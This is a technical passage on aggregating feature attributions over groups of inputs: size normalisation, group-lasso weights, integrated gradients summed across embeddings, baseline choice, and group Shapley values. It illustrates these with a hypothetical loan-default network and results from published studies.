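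The larger group scored about twice as high as the smaller one. The three useful features were about equally important, so if each counts as 1, the groups have totals of 2 and 1. Dividing by size gives $2/6 \approx 0.33$ for the larger group and $1/2 = 0.50$ for the smaller, which reverses the order. Au and colleagues object that a user might well prefer the larger group because it contains more information, and they conclude that whether dividing is useful depends on the user's question.

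Choosing a group by its normalised score leads to a larger prediction error here. Each useful feature contributes a variance of $4/12 = 1/3$ to the outcome, which has a total variance of 2, including 1 from noise. An ideal model that used only the larger group would have a mean squared error of 1.33, and one that used only the smaller group would have an error of 1.67. Compared with choosing the larger group, choosing the smaller one for its higher average would use four fewer columns but lose a third of the explainable variance.

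If the user can select single features from the groups, neither is the best choice, because $X_1$ and $X_3$ give an error of 1.33 with only two columns. Au and colleagues recommend a similar approach. When groups do not interact, the Shapley scores of single features add up approximately to the group's score, so users can see which features matter and remove the rest. This makes the model sparser without penalising a group for its useless members.

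Dividing by size suits an analyst who can use only a fixed number of columns, each of which takes the same effort to obtain. If the importance of several groups together equals the sum of their separate importances, choosing groups in order of importance per column is sensible. In the loan network, however, the effort per column varies, because asking an applicant for a written text takes the same effort whether the engineer encodes it as 64 numbers or 768.

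### Padding a group with useless columns

The four useless features in Au and colleagues' larger group are an example of padding. Without them, the group would average $2/2 = 1$ and rank above the smaller group by either rule. If an engineer appends $m$ useless columns to a group of $k$ and the model ignores them, the group's total importance stays the same, but its mean falls to $k/(k+m)$ of its former value. Adding nine such columns to age, a single number, would cut its mean to a tenth.

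Gregorutti and colleagues measured the effect of padding on random forests, which may not ignore useless columns completely. They simulated 1,000 observations of a group in which only one column was correlated with the outcome, at 0.9, and varied the group's size from 1 to 16. The group's importance should be $2 \times 0.9^2 = 1.62$ at every size, according to their theorem. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated importance did not change as the group grew from 2 columns to 16. The normalised score must therefore have fallen to an eighth of its value over that range, although the group was just as useful for prediction. The researchers regard this as an advantage for variable selection because it favours small groups.

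Dividing a group's score by its size means that *re-encoding* an input, or writing the same information in different or more columns while the model's predictions stay the same, can change the input's score. This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to know what a model relies on. Suppose one lender's network takes age in whole years as a single number, another's uses a one-hot column for each year from 18 to 80, and the two networks make identical predictions for every applicant. Age has the same total permutation importance in both, but its mean importance per column is 63 times smaller in the second network. An auditor who ranked inputs by their means could conclude that only the first lender relies heavily on age.

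### Between the total and the mean

Both rules belong to a family of scores with an adjustable exponent:

$$I_a(G) = \frac{I(G)}{|G|^a}$$

With $a = 0$ the score is the total, and with $a = 1$ it is the mean per component. Values in between penalise size less than the mean does. The table shows the scores under three exponents for Au and colleagues' groups, with each useful feature again counted as 1, and for the loan network, with assumed total importances of 1 for age, 4 for region and 10 for text.

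| Group | Size | $a = 0$ | $a = 1/2$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, all six features | 6 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Larger group, useful features only | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Smaller group | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Region | 8 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Text | 64 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.16 |

In Au and colleagues' example, the larger group still leads at $a = 1/2$ but no longer does once $a$ exceeds about 0.63. In the loan network, a different input ranks first at each exponent in the table. Text leads when $a$ is below 0.44, region when it is between 0.44 and 0.67, and age when it is higher. An analyst who chooses the exponent after seeing the scores can therefore determine which input ranks first.

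Padding a group with useless columns lowers its score for every exponent $a$ above zero, but smaller exponents lower it less. Doubling the group's size this way halves its score at $a = 1$ and reduces it by 29% at $a = 1/2$.

The effect of an exponent also depends on the units of the score. Permutation importance under squared error is a variance, so for independent columns with equal effects it grows in proportion to $k$, and $a = 1$ cancels the growth. The group score in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* is an average absolute contribution, which for independent columns grows only as $\sqrt{k}$. For that score, $a = 1/2$ cancels the growth, and $a = 1$ would penalize large groups even if their columns were as useful as those of small groups. Dividing the square root of permutation importance by $\sqrt{|G|}$ gives the same ranking as dividing the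 original score by $|G|$.

### Root-size weights in the group lasso

The square root of group size has a long history in regression. The lasso is a regression method that adds a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The *group lasso* applies the penalty to whole groups, so that all of a group's coefficients are zero or none are. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(Y, X; \beta) + \lambda \sum_G \gamma_G \,\lVert \beta_G \rVert_2$$

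where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model fits, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty and $\gamma_G$ is a weight for each group. The usual weight is $\gamma_G = \sqrt{|G|}$, which Yuan and Lin proposed in 2006.

*Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization* (2013) derives the weight from the requirement that groups of pure noise should all be equally likely to enter the model. A group enters when the vector $X_G^{\top} r$ is long enough, where $r$ is the part of the outcome that the model has not yet explained. If $r$ is nothing but noise $\varepsilon$ with variance 1, the expected squared length is

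$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X_G^{\top}\varepsilon \rVert_2^2 = \lVert X_G \rVert_F^2$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the squares of the entries in the group's columns. If the columns each have length 1 and are at right angles, this sum equals $|G|$, so the vector's typical length is $\sqrt{|G|}$. Without the weight, a group of 64 useless columns would produce a vector about eight times as long as that from a single useless column, and would enter the model far more easily. *Group descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized linear and logistic regression models* (2012) likewise explains that larger groups tend to correlate more strongly with the residuals, and that the square root of the group size compensates for this.

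The weight also affects groups with real effects. Brzyski, Gossmann and colleagues (2016), in *Group SLOPE*, analysed this for a relative of the group lasso that controls the expected share of useless groups among those it selects. They measure a group's effect by $\lVert X_G\beta_G \rVert_2$, the length of its contribution to the predictions over all rows. If the groups are at right angles to one another and the noise has variance 1, the method ranks them by a quantity whose expected value is approximately

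$$\frac{1}{w_G}\sqrt{\,l_G + \lVert X_G\beta_G \rVert_2^2\,}$$

Here $w_G$ is the group's weight and $l_G$ is the number of linearly independent columns in the group. The $l_G$ term comes from noise and the other term from the real effect. With $w_G = \sqrt{l_G}$, all useless groups have about the same expected score, as intended. Two useful groups have similar scores when their squared effects per column are similar. For centred columns, the squared effect is proportional to the variance of the group's part of the function. Dividing this length by the square root of the group's size therefore compares useful groups in the same way as Gregorutti and colleagues do when they divide by the size itself.

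Brzyski and colleagues tested three weightings on 1,000 groups of three to seven columns, in which the effects of the useful groups were proportional to $\sqrt{l_G}$. With weights of $\sqrt{l_G}$, each group size made up about an equal share of the useful groups that the method found. Equal weights favored larger groups, and weights of $l_G$ favored smaller ones. The share of useless groups among those selected was very similar for all three weightings, because the method adjusts its thresholds to the weights.

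These results do not by themselves justify dividing attributions by $\sqrt{|G|}$. The group lasso has to decide, while fitting a model to noisy data, whether a group belongs in it. An importance score describes a model that already exists, and some scores have no noise term that grows with size. Suppose that a group is independent of the outcome and of all other inputs. Replacing its values with another draw from the same distribution then leaves the expected error on new data unchanged, even if the network has overfitted the group. The group's expected permutation importance is therefore zero whether it has one column or 768, and there is no growth to correct. (Estimates from a finite dataset still vary around zero.)

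Other scores accumulate noise as groups grow, but not all at this rate. For example, dividing the absolute sum by $\sqrt{k}$ would leave much of its growth.

Dividing is also a crude way to remove noise, because it shrinks the real effect as well. In Brzyski and colleagues' formula, a text group with 64 independent columns and a squared effect of 64 has an expected squared score of 128 before weighting. A single column with a squared effect of 4 has an expected squared score of 5. Dividing by the number of columns gives 2 for the text and 5 for the single column, so the single column ranks first despite its much smaller effect. Subtracting the expected noise instead gives 64 and 4, the true squared effects. An analyst can estimate the noise for a group of a given size, for example by scoring random groups of that size, and subtract it.

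Useless columns make a group's effect harder to distinguish from noise during model selection. Brzyski and colleagues simulated traits using the genetic data of 5,402 people, with two columns for each of 26,233 markers. The additive column counts copies of the rarer variant, and the dominance column marks people with exactly one copy. When only the additive columns had effects, selecting markers as two-column groups had about 13% less power to detect real effects than searching the additive columns alone. When the dominance effects were also large, selecting groups had about 13% more power. A second column is therefore worth including only if it carries enough information to make up for the added difficulty of detecting the group's effect.

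### Counting something other than columns

The regression literature often replaces the number of columns in a group with a quantity that depends less on how the inputs are encoded. Brzyski and colleagues use the group's rank, the number of linearly independent columns it contains. *Predicting Responses from Weighted Networks with Node Covariates* (2022) does the same in a group lasso for brain-imaging data. It replaces each group's columns with orthogonal columns that carry the same information, then sets the group's weight from the number of columns that remain.

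Rank removes some of the effects of padding. Duplicating all 64 columns of the text embedding would double the group's size but leave its rank at 64, and columns that are always zero would not add to the rank. Columns of random noise would still add 1 each, because they are linearly independent of the others. Rank also gives a column that barely varies between applicants the same weight as one that varies widely.

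The derivation in *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization* leads to no size correction for one-hot columns. Every row has exactly one 1, so the squares of the entries add up to the number of rows, $n$, however many categories there are. The paper therefore gives all categorical variables the same weight. In effect, the weight reflects the number of active columns in each row, which is always one for a one-hot group. By this count, an analyst would divide the score for the loan network's eight region columns by 1 instead of 8.

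*Adaptive Lasso and group-Lasso for functional Poisson regression* (2014) describes weights proportional to $\sqrt{|G|}$ as current practice, but proposes estimating them from the data, using the smallest weights that still exceed the noise in each group. A group with little noise gets a small weight even if it has many columns.

When groups overlap, the weights can determine whether a group is ever selected. *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (2011) concludes that for every group to be useful, weights should increase with group size, "but not too quickly". These weights apply to penalties during fitting and, like the others here, do not identify a correct divisor for a trained network's scores.

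### Who divides, and for which models

Valentin, Harkotte and Popov (2020), in *Interpreting neural decoding models using grouped model reliance*, divide by group size by default. ("Neural" in their title refers to brain activity.) Ten participants memorised one, four or seven digits while electrodes recorded the electrical activity of their brains. For each participant, the researchers trained a random forest to predict the number of digits from the strength of the activity at 40 frequencies and 122 electrodes, 4,880 columns in total. They then grouped the columns into frequency bands and scored each band by

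$$\mathrm{MR}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\left(\frac{e_{\text{shuffled}}}{e_{\text{original}}} - 1\right)$$

where $e$ is the share of wrong predictions. They explain the divisor as a penalty for large groups, such as the gamma band with its 20 frequencies, compared with smaller ones such as the alpha band with 5.

The alpha band ranked first for nine of the ten participants. Valentin and colleagues found that it was also the most important band overall without the division, so their main finding does not depend on the divisor. Separate models trained on each band alone also supported the importance of alpha, and support vector machines, a different type of model, gave similar results. The result for the remaining participant is less certain because the top-ranked band, theta, has only three frequencies. To tie with theta after the division, alpha would need an undivided score 1.67 times as high.

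Dividing by group size is easier to defend here than in the loan network because the columns form a regular grid. Each column covers one hertz at one electrode, so the normalised score measures the network's reliance per hertz per electrode. Measuring twice as many frequencies in every band would halve all the scores and leave the ranking unchanged. The loan network's columns have no such common unit, since one holds an applicant's age and another holds one dimension of a text embedding.

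Dividing by group size makes individual scores harder to interpret. The forests were right 48.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for guessing. If shuffling a band reduced a model from this average accuracy to guessing, its error would rise by 29%. Dividing that increase by the alpha band's 610 columns gives a score of 0.0005.

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú et al., 2021) explains estimates of household poverty using the signed mean of the feature scores in each group, such as assets, occupation or housing. The model, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, predicts income per person. A feature's score is the average difference between a household's prediction and the predictions after substituting values from households below the poverty line. Social institutions in Costa Rica use the resulting platform to help assess households.

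In this case, the divisor may not affect the explanation. Carrillo and colleagues propose showing, for each feature group, a household's percentile among households in poverty. Every household has the same number of asset features, so dividing all their asset scores by that number cannot change anyone's percentile. A bigger concern is that positive and negative scores can cancel in the signed mean.

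Most of the direct evidence on dividing by size comes from tree-based models, especially random forests. Gregorutti and colleagues suggested extending their method to neural networks, and *DocXEval* does correct for group size in networks that read documents. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) uses integrated gradients and two other gradient-based scores to explain networks trained on brain scans. It only warns that the magnitude of a categorical variable's grouped score can depend on how many indicator columns encode it.

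The detailed results from random forests may not carry over to neural networks, because the type of model can affect group scores even when the groups are the same size. In another simulation, Au and colleagues gave three groups the same influence on the outcome but different correlations among their features. Under permutation-based methods, the least correlated group's average score was less than half that of the most correlated group, and the distortion was stronger for a random forest than for a support vector machine. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to rely on the groups to different degrees, since neither model used the grouping during training. Dividing by a power of group size would not correct this distortion, whatever the exponent, because the groups were the same size.

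## Adding up gradient-based attributions within a vector

Integrated gradients scores don't need to be divided by group size, which would make them depend on how an input is encoded. The signed sum of the scores in a group measures how much of the prediction's change comes from moving the whole vector away from its baseline. Linear re-encodings of the vector don't change that sum.

### From component scores to a group total

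Let $d_i = x_i - x'_i$ be the distance that component $i$ moves between the baseline and the input. Its integrated gradient is $d_i$ times the average of its partial derivative along the straight line between them. Since $d_i$ is constant along the line, it can go inside the integral, and adding the scores of a group $G$ gives

$$\sum_{i \in G} \phi_i = \int_0^1 \sum_{i \in G} \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha d)}{\partial x_i}\, d_i \; d\alpha = \int_0^1 \nabla_G f(x' + \alpha d) \cdot d_G \; d\alpha$$

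Here $\nabla_G f$ contains the group's partial derivatives, and $d_G$ is the group's displacement, which lists how far each component moves. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. At each point on the line, it equals the rate at which the group's movement changes the output, and the integral adds up that rate from the baseline to the input.

By the chain rule, the dot products of all the groups add up to the output's rate of change along the line, and the integral of that rate is $f(x) - f(x')$. Group totals therefore satisfy completeness whenever each component belongs to exactly one group. If the loan network's estimated probability of default rises from 0.10 at the baseline to 0.32, the totals for age, region and text add up to 0.22, however many columns each has.

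In nonlinear models, a group's total usually differs from the effect of returning only that group to its baseline, because all the groups change together along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each input scores 1/2, but returning either one to zero lowers the output by 1.

### Linear re-encoding

Suppose an engineer replaces a group's numbers $x_G$ with $z_G = A x_G + b$, where $A$ is a matrix and $b$ a constant vector, and adapts the network so that the new version, $g$, gives the same output as $f$ for all values. The engineer re-encodes the baseline by the same formula. The constant $b$ then cancels, so the new displacement is $A d_G$, and the straight line between baseline and input remains straight. The chain rule gives $\nabla_{x_G} f = A^{\top} \nabla_{z_G} g$, and so

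$$\nabla_{z_G} g \cdot (A d_G) = (A^{\top} \nabla_{z_G} g) \cdot d_G = \nabla_{x_G} f \cdot d_G$$

Re-encoding a group does not change the integrand at any point on the line, so the group's total does not change either. *Why Groups Matter* gives a different proof for invertible $A$. Re-encoding one group does not affect the scores of components outside it, and completeness fixes the sum of all scores, so the group's total must stay the same.

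The chain-rule argument does not need an inverse, so it also applies to formulas that add columns. An engineer could duplicate all 64 text columns, or expand them to 768 with a linear formula, without changing the text's total attribution. The signed mean per component would fall to half its original value with duplication and to a twelfth with expansion.

A two-dimensional example shows how the other rules behave under rotation. It uses a group with values (3, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) and the function $f = 2x_1 - x_2$, whose gradient is (2, −1) everywhere. The table gives the component scores in the original coordinates, after rotating the axes by 45 degrees, and after rotating them so that the first axis points along the input.

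| Coordinates | Input | Gradient | Component scores | Signed sum | Absolute sum | L2 norm | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (6, −1) | 5 | 7 | 6.08 | 6 |
| Turned by 45° | (2.83, −1.41) | (0.71, −2.12) | (2, 3) | 5 | 5 | 3.61 | 3 |
| First axis along input | (3.16, 0) | (1.58, −1.58) | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The function and the input are the same in every row. Only the signed sum is too.

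The last row illustrates a condition that Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on attribution inside neural networks, adds to the usual axioms. If one axis points along the vector, the component on that axis should receive the full score and the others, which are inactive, should receive zero. The post argues that when gradients are integrated along a path, only a straight path meets this condition for every function. A curved path also moves along the other axes, which can give them a score. The condition suits embeddings and hidden layers because their axes usually have no meaning of their own.

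Shapley values computed for single components lack this stability. *Why Groups Matter* shows this with its two counts of past-due payments, $x_1$ for those less than three months late and $x_2$ for later ones. A lender could equally record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. The model is

$$f = \sigma(-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For the input (0, 40, 20) and a baseline of zeros, the summed Shapley values of the two past-due columns are about 1/2 in the first encoding and 2/3 in the second. Integrated gradients gives them 0.80 in both, because late payments account for 80 of the 100 points by which the expression inside $\sigma$ rises.

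The invariance has two limits. First, non-linear re-encodings, such as replacing an amount with a ratio, can change the total. Treating the group as one player avoids this problem. Second, the two networks must agree along the whole line, including at points that no real applicant could occupy. Suppose $u$ is a column that is always 0 or 1, and $w$ is another input. The functions $uw$ and $u^2w$ give the same prediction for every applicant. But with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), $u$ gets an attribution of 1/2 under the first and 2/3 under the second, because integrated gradients also uses values of $u$ between 0 and 1.

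### Means, norms and plain gradients

The signed per-component mean keeps the direction of a group's effect, but it divides each group's total by its number of components, which varies between groups, so the means no longer add up to the change in the prediction.

Norms lose more information because they discard signs, and they also depend on the direction of the axes. For a linear function, rotating the axes can give the absolute sum any value from the size of the signed sum up to the length of the displacement times the length of the gradient. In the example above, this range is 5 to 7.07. For a 64-component embedding whose gradient and displacement point in unrelated directions, the upper limit is typically about ten times the lower one. A large absolute sum may therefore reflect the choice of axes more than the text.

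Whether this loss matters depends partly on how much an analyst values completeness. In the comments on Apollo Research's post, one reader doubts that attributions need to add up to anything, and a reply argues that scores without a bound of this kind are hardly attributions at all. Apollo Research itself gives up completeness when it combines scores across many data points. It takes their root mean square because positive and negative attributions could cancel in its earlier attempts.

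Plain gradients, by contrast, contain no displacement, so they have no total to preserve. The sum of a gradient's components measures how fast the output would change if every component of the input vector rose by the same amount, and in an embedding that direction is arbitrary. In the table above, the sum is 1 in the original coordinates, −1.41 after the 45-degree turn and 0 in the last row.

The L2 norm of the gradient is 2.24 in all three. It is the output's maximum rate of change per unit of distance in any direction, so it is a reasonable measure of *sensitivity*. An analyst can use it to find which word's vector would affect the output most if moved slightly. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, likewise describe gradients as explaining the derivatives of the output rather than its value.

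Sensitivity is harder to compare between inputs of different kinds because it depends on their units. Doubling every number in an embedding and adjusting the network to give the same output halves the gradient norm. Comparing age with text means comparing the effect of one year with the effect of one unit of distance in the embedding, and there is no natural way to convert between these units. The norm also tends to grow with the number of elements in the vector.

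The dot product with the displacement ignores some of this sensitivity. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) notes that the dot product removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the word's vector. That part describes how the output would change if the vector turned towards another point in the embedding space, and the researchers know of no simple way to interpret it.

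### Experiments with text classifiers

Several experiments have compared ways of combining the scores of an embedding's dimensions into one score per word. All word vectors in a model have the same length, so these experiments test the effect of signs and cancellation but not the effect of vector length. Where they report the mean of signed scores, the sum would have given the same ranking.

Most of this evidence predates 2025. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) considered the L2 norm of the gradient, the sum of its components and its dot product with the embedding. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) compared the mean and L2 norm of gradients for three models on three datasets, using an average of several quality measures. The L2 norm scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.084, but the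 difference was usually small.

*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) used the L2 norm of the gradient because *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* had found it the most faithful way to locate words that the language model BERT used as shortcuts. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) gives a counterexample from a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In one negative review, the words with the largest gradient norms were neutral and unrelated to its sentiment. This is only one example, but it fits what the norm measures, since a word can have a large gradient without having pushed the classifier towards the label it predicted.

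*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* is the fullest of the older comparisons. It tests attribution methods on two multilingual models, each trained with three random seeds to judge whether one English sentence follows from another. The first test scores the words of English sentences and of their Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. It then measures the rank correlation between the scores of matching words, on the assumption that a faithful method should score them similarly. The second test, on models trained only on English, measures how well high scores pick out the words that people highlighted as reasons for the answer. A perfect score is 1 in both tests.

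| Component scores | Translations, mean | Translations, L2 | Highlights, mean | Highlights, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Activations of a layer | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The norm performs much better for the two methods with signed scores, but it makes almost no difference for absolute gradients, whose components cannot cancel.

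These results are weaker evidence against the signed sum than they appear. The activations in the last row don't depend on which output is being explained, yet their norm scored 0.70 on the translation test, close to the best result. A method can therefore do well on this test by giving the same words large scores in every language, even if those scores are unrelated to the prediction. The highlights don't have signs, so a person might well have highlighted a word that strongly opposed the answer, which the signed mean would rank last. The comparison did not include the absolute value of each word's sum, which would have separated the effect of signs between words from cancellation within each word's vector.

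A third test gave the norm a much smaller advantage. The researchers removed the highest-scoring words and measured how far the predicted probability fell, with a larger fall being better. For integrated gradients, the average fall was 0.304 with the mean and 0.310 with the norm. They also tried keeping only the highest-scoring words, where a smaller fall is better. In that version, the mean did better when they explained the model's loss instead of its top prediction, with a fall of 0.231 against 0.280. The researchers attribute the small differences to noise, because deleting words creates sentences unlike those the model was trained on.

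In a newer study, Arras and colleagues tested six language models on choosing between a singular and a plural verb in about 29,000 real sentences, and explained the difference between the two verbs' scores. The verb's subject determines the right answer, so a good explanation should rank it first. The table gives the average of one divided by the subject's rank, which is 1 if the subject always comes first. For the gradient norm, they tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm and reported the better one.

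| Model | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | AttnLRP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.705 | 0.149 |
| BERT large | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.580 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.634 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.658 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.814 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.764 | 0.326 |

The norm beat the dot product on BERT and GPT-2 but did worse on both Llama models, where neither was much better than random scores. Earlier researchers may therefore have preferred norms partly because of the models they had at the time.

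AttnLRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the components of each layer. Arras and colleagues show that it amounts to gradient times input with modified gradients, so a word's score is again the sum of signed values across its embedding. AttnLRP's strong results suggest that ordinary gradient times input performs poorly because of its gradients rather than because it sums signed values. The study left out integrated gradients because analysts cannot tune settings such as the baseline without known right answers.

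### Choosing a baseline for an embedding

Re-encoding a group leaves its total unchanged only if the re-encoded baseline represents the same reference point. A different reference point gives a different total, which can change the ranking even when every total is exact. Suppose the loan network is linear and that, for one applicant, age contributes 2 and region contributes 4. Suppose also that the text embedding has only two components, with values (3, 1) and a gradient of (2, −1).

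| Baseline for the text | Its embedding | Displacement | Text total | Text's rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 5 | First |
| Average embedding | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | Third |
| Padding token | (4, 0) | (−1, 1) | −3 | Second |

A padding token is a filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. With padding tokens as the baseline, the text even appears to lower the score. All three totals are correct, but each compares the application with a different baseline: a vector of zeros, an average text or no text. In a linear network, changing the text's baseline shifts its total by the same amount for every applicant, so applicants keep the same ranking by text contribution. In a non-linear network, the change can also alter the totals for age and region.

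*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) uses four baselines for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the mask token's embedding, the padding token's embedding, and the average of all the model's input embeddings. In each case it leaves the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text unchanged, so their displacement and therefore their scores are zero. It also recommends a baseline whose output is close to zero, because the attributions then add up to the prediction. For the loan network, such a baseline would be an applicant almost certain to repay, but a lender may prefer a comparison with a typical applicant.

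Zero is a common default baseline, but the origin of an embedding space can be arbitrary, so *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* subtracts the average embedding from each word's vector before taking the dot product with the gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting of the method and examines the assumptions behind each choice. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, the documentation for the explanation library Alibi, gives the example of a network that classifies photographs as day or night. With a black image as the baseline, dark pixels score zero, although they are probably the evidence for night.

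Chen, Lundberg and Lee found a similar bias in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. Dark pixels in the images they classified received little credit against a black baseline, but much more when they averaged the attributions over 1,000 random training images used as baselines. Averaging attributions over many baselines differs from using the average input as a single baseline, except in linear models. Averaging over baselines suits the loan network's region columns because each baseline is a real applicant with one region, whereas the average applicant would live partly in all eight. It also works with group totals, since adding within a group and averaging over baselines can be done in either order.

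Analysts can also choose baselines to make the comparison they want. In the same paper, the researchers explained a prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. With baselines from the general population, his age and sex were very important. With baselines from other older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more.

### Groups that overlap or leave components out

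The same paper also proposes a *group rescale rule* for groups that overlap or leave some components out. The researchers needed it for networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast cancer from gene activity. They grouped the genes by biological pathway, and one gene can belong to several pathways or to none.

The rule starts with the signed sum for each group, $\phi^0_G$, including the residual group. If a component belongs to two groups, its score counts twice, and the sums no longer add up to the change in the prediction. The rule therefore multiplies every sum by the same factor. To restore completeness, the factor has to be

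$$\frac{\sum_i \phi_i}{\sum_j \phi^0_{G_j}}$$

where the top adds the component scores and the bottom adds the group sums. (Both the preprint and the published version print the ratio the other way up, which would not restore completeness.)

Suppose four genes score 4, 2, 3 and 1. One pathway contains the first and second, another contains the second and third, and the fourth gene is in the residual group. The sums are 6, 5 and 1, which add up to 12, while the genes' scores add up to 10. Multiplying each sum by 10/12 gives 5.0, 4.2 and 0.8.

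The residual group's score falls from 1 to 0.8 in this example, although its only gene is in no other group. The rule can also fail when scores have opposite signs. If three genes have scores of 4, −3 and 2, and the pathways again contain the first two genes and the last two, the pathway sums are 1 and −1. These add up to zero, so multiplying them by a common factor cannot give the required total of 3.

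The paper mentions that the members of a group could have unequal weights but does not test this. One such scheme is to divide each gene's score among its pathways with weights that add up to 1, which ensures completeness without rescaling. If each gene's weights are equal, the first example gives 5, 4 and 1, and the second gives 2.5 and 0.5.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee found support in earlier biological research for several of their highest-ranked pathways, but this does not show whether pathways with many genes rank highly because of their size. When groups cover all the components without overlap, as in the loan network, the factor is 1 and the rule is the ordinary signed sum.

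### What software libraries do

*IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for the open-source explanation library Captum, applies integrated gradients to a classifier of film reviews. It uses the padding token as the baseline for every word and adds up the scores across each word's 100 embedding dimensions. For display, it then divides each word's score by the L2 norm of all the word scores in the review. This does not affect how the words rank within a review, but the displayed scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction. Scores from different reviews are not comparable either, because each review has its own divisor.

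Seldon's library can also calculate scores at the embedding layer, with zeros as the default baseline. It returns one score for every element of the layer, so the user has to choose how to aggregate the scores across the embedding dimensions.

Recent research still uses both sums and norms. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) sums gradient times input across the embedding rather than taking an L2 norm, because the sum preserves the sign. *GBC* (2026) uses gradients to measure how strongly one language-model agent's output depends on another's, and defines versions with the L1 norm of the gradient and with gradient times input.

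*Enabling Deep Model Explainability with Integrated Gradients at Uber*, published in October 2025, describes the ride-hailing company's system. Uber's models convert categories into embeddings. Because a category label has no gradient, Uber's engineers calculate integrated gradients at the embedding layers, then combine the scores into one for each category. Users can choose a baseline of zeros, means, medians or their own values. In tests on classification and regression, removing the inputs that integrated gradients ranked highest harmed the models more than removing those chosen by three other methods, although the post gives no figures.

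The post mentions several ways of combining the scores but gives no formula for any of them. The choice of method can matter more here than in the text experiments, because a model may use single numbers alongside embeddings of different lengths. It could also affect spending, because product teams at Uber use the scores to justify the cost of collecting new data.

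## Treating a whole group as one player in Shapley values

An analyst can give a group a Shapley value by adding up the Shapley values of its components, or by treating each group as one player, so that all its components join and leave together. Both methods satisfy completeness, but they can divide the same prediction differently, and only the first depends directly on the number of components.

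For a network with $m$ groups, the value of group $G$ as one player is

$$\phi_G = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{G\}) - v(T)\big]$$

The sum runs over all sets $T$ of other groups, and $|T|$ counts groups, not components. With only two groups, $G$ and $H$, the value is the average of what $G$ adds alone and what it adds after $H$:

$$\phi_G = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(G) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(G, H) - v(H)\big]$$

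The payoff $v(T)$ is the output when the analyst knows only the groups in $T$, so the other groups need substitute values. *Baseline* Shapley values use the baseline. *Marginal* Shapley values average the output over values from other rows of the data, regardless of what the known groups contain. *Conditional* Shapley values average only over values that are likely given the known groups.

### A network that needs only one active column

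Consider a network with one column for age and $k$ columns for text, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if any column is active and 0 otherwise. The baseline is all zeros, and every column is active for the applicant in question. The first column to join raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, because the later ones add nothing. Each of the $k+1$ columns comes first equally often, so the text columns together get

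$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

When each text column is a separate player, the text's total share is 0.50 with one column, 0.89 with 8 and 0.98 with 64. If the whole text is treated as one player instead, it joins before age in half of the orders, so its share is always 0.50.

Adding up component values does not always favour the larger group. The table gives the text's summed share in this network and three others. When the text is treated as one player, it gets 1/2 in all four.

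| The network outputs 1 when | $k=1$ | $k=8$ | $k=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any column is active | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All columns are active | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Age and at least one text column are active | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Age is active, or all text columns are | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In the third network, age gets the credit whenever at least one text column joins before it. With 64 text columns, that happens in 64 of every 65 orders. The summed share therefore depends on both how the columns combine and how many there are.

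Whether 0.98 is a fair share for the text in the first network depends on what the columns represent. If they are answers to 64 different questions, each of which could have produced the prediction without the others, it is reasonable to give each column as much credit as age. If they encode a single answer, the text gets extra credit because of how it was encoded.

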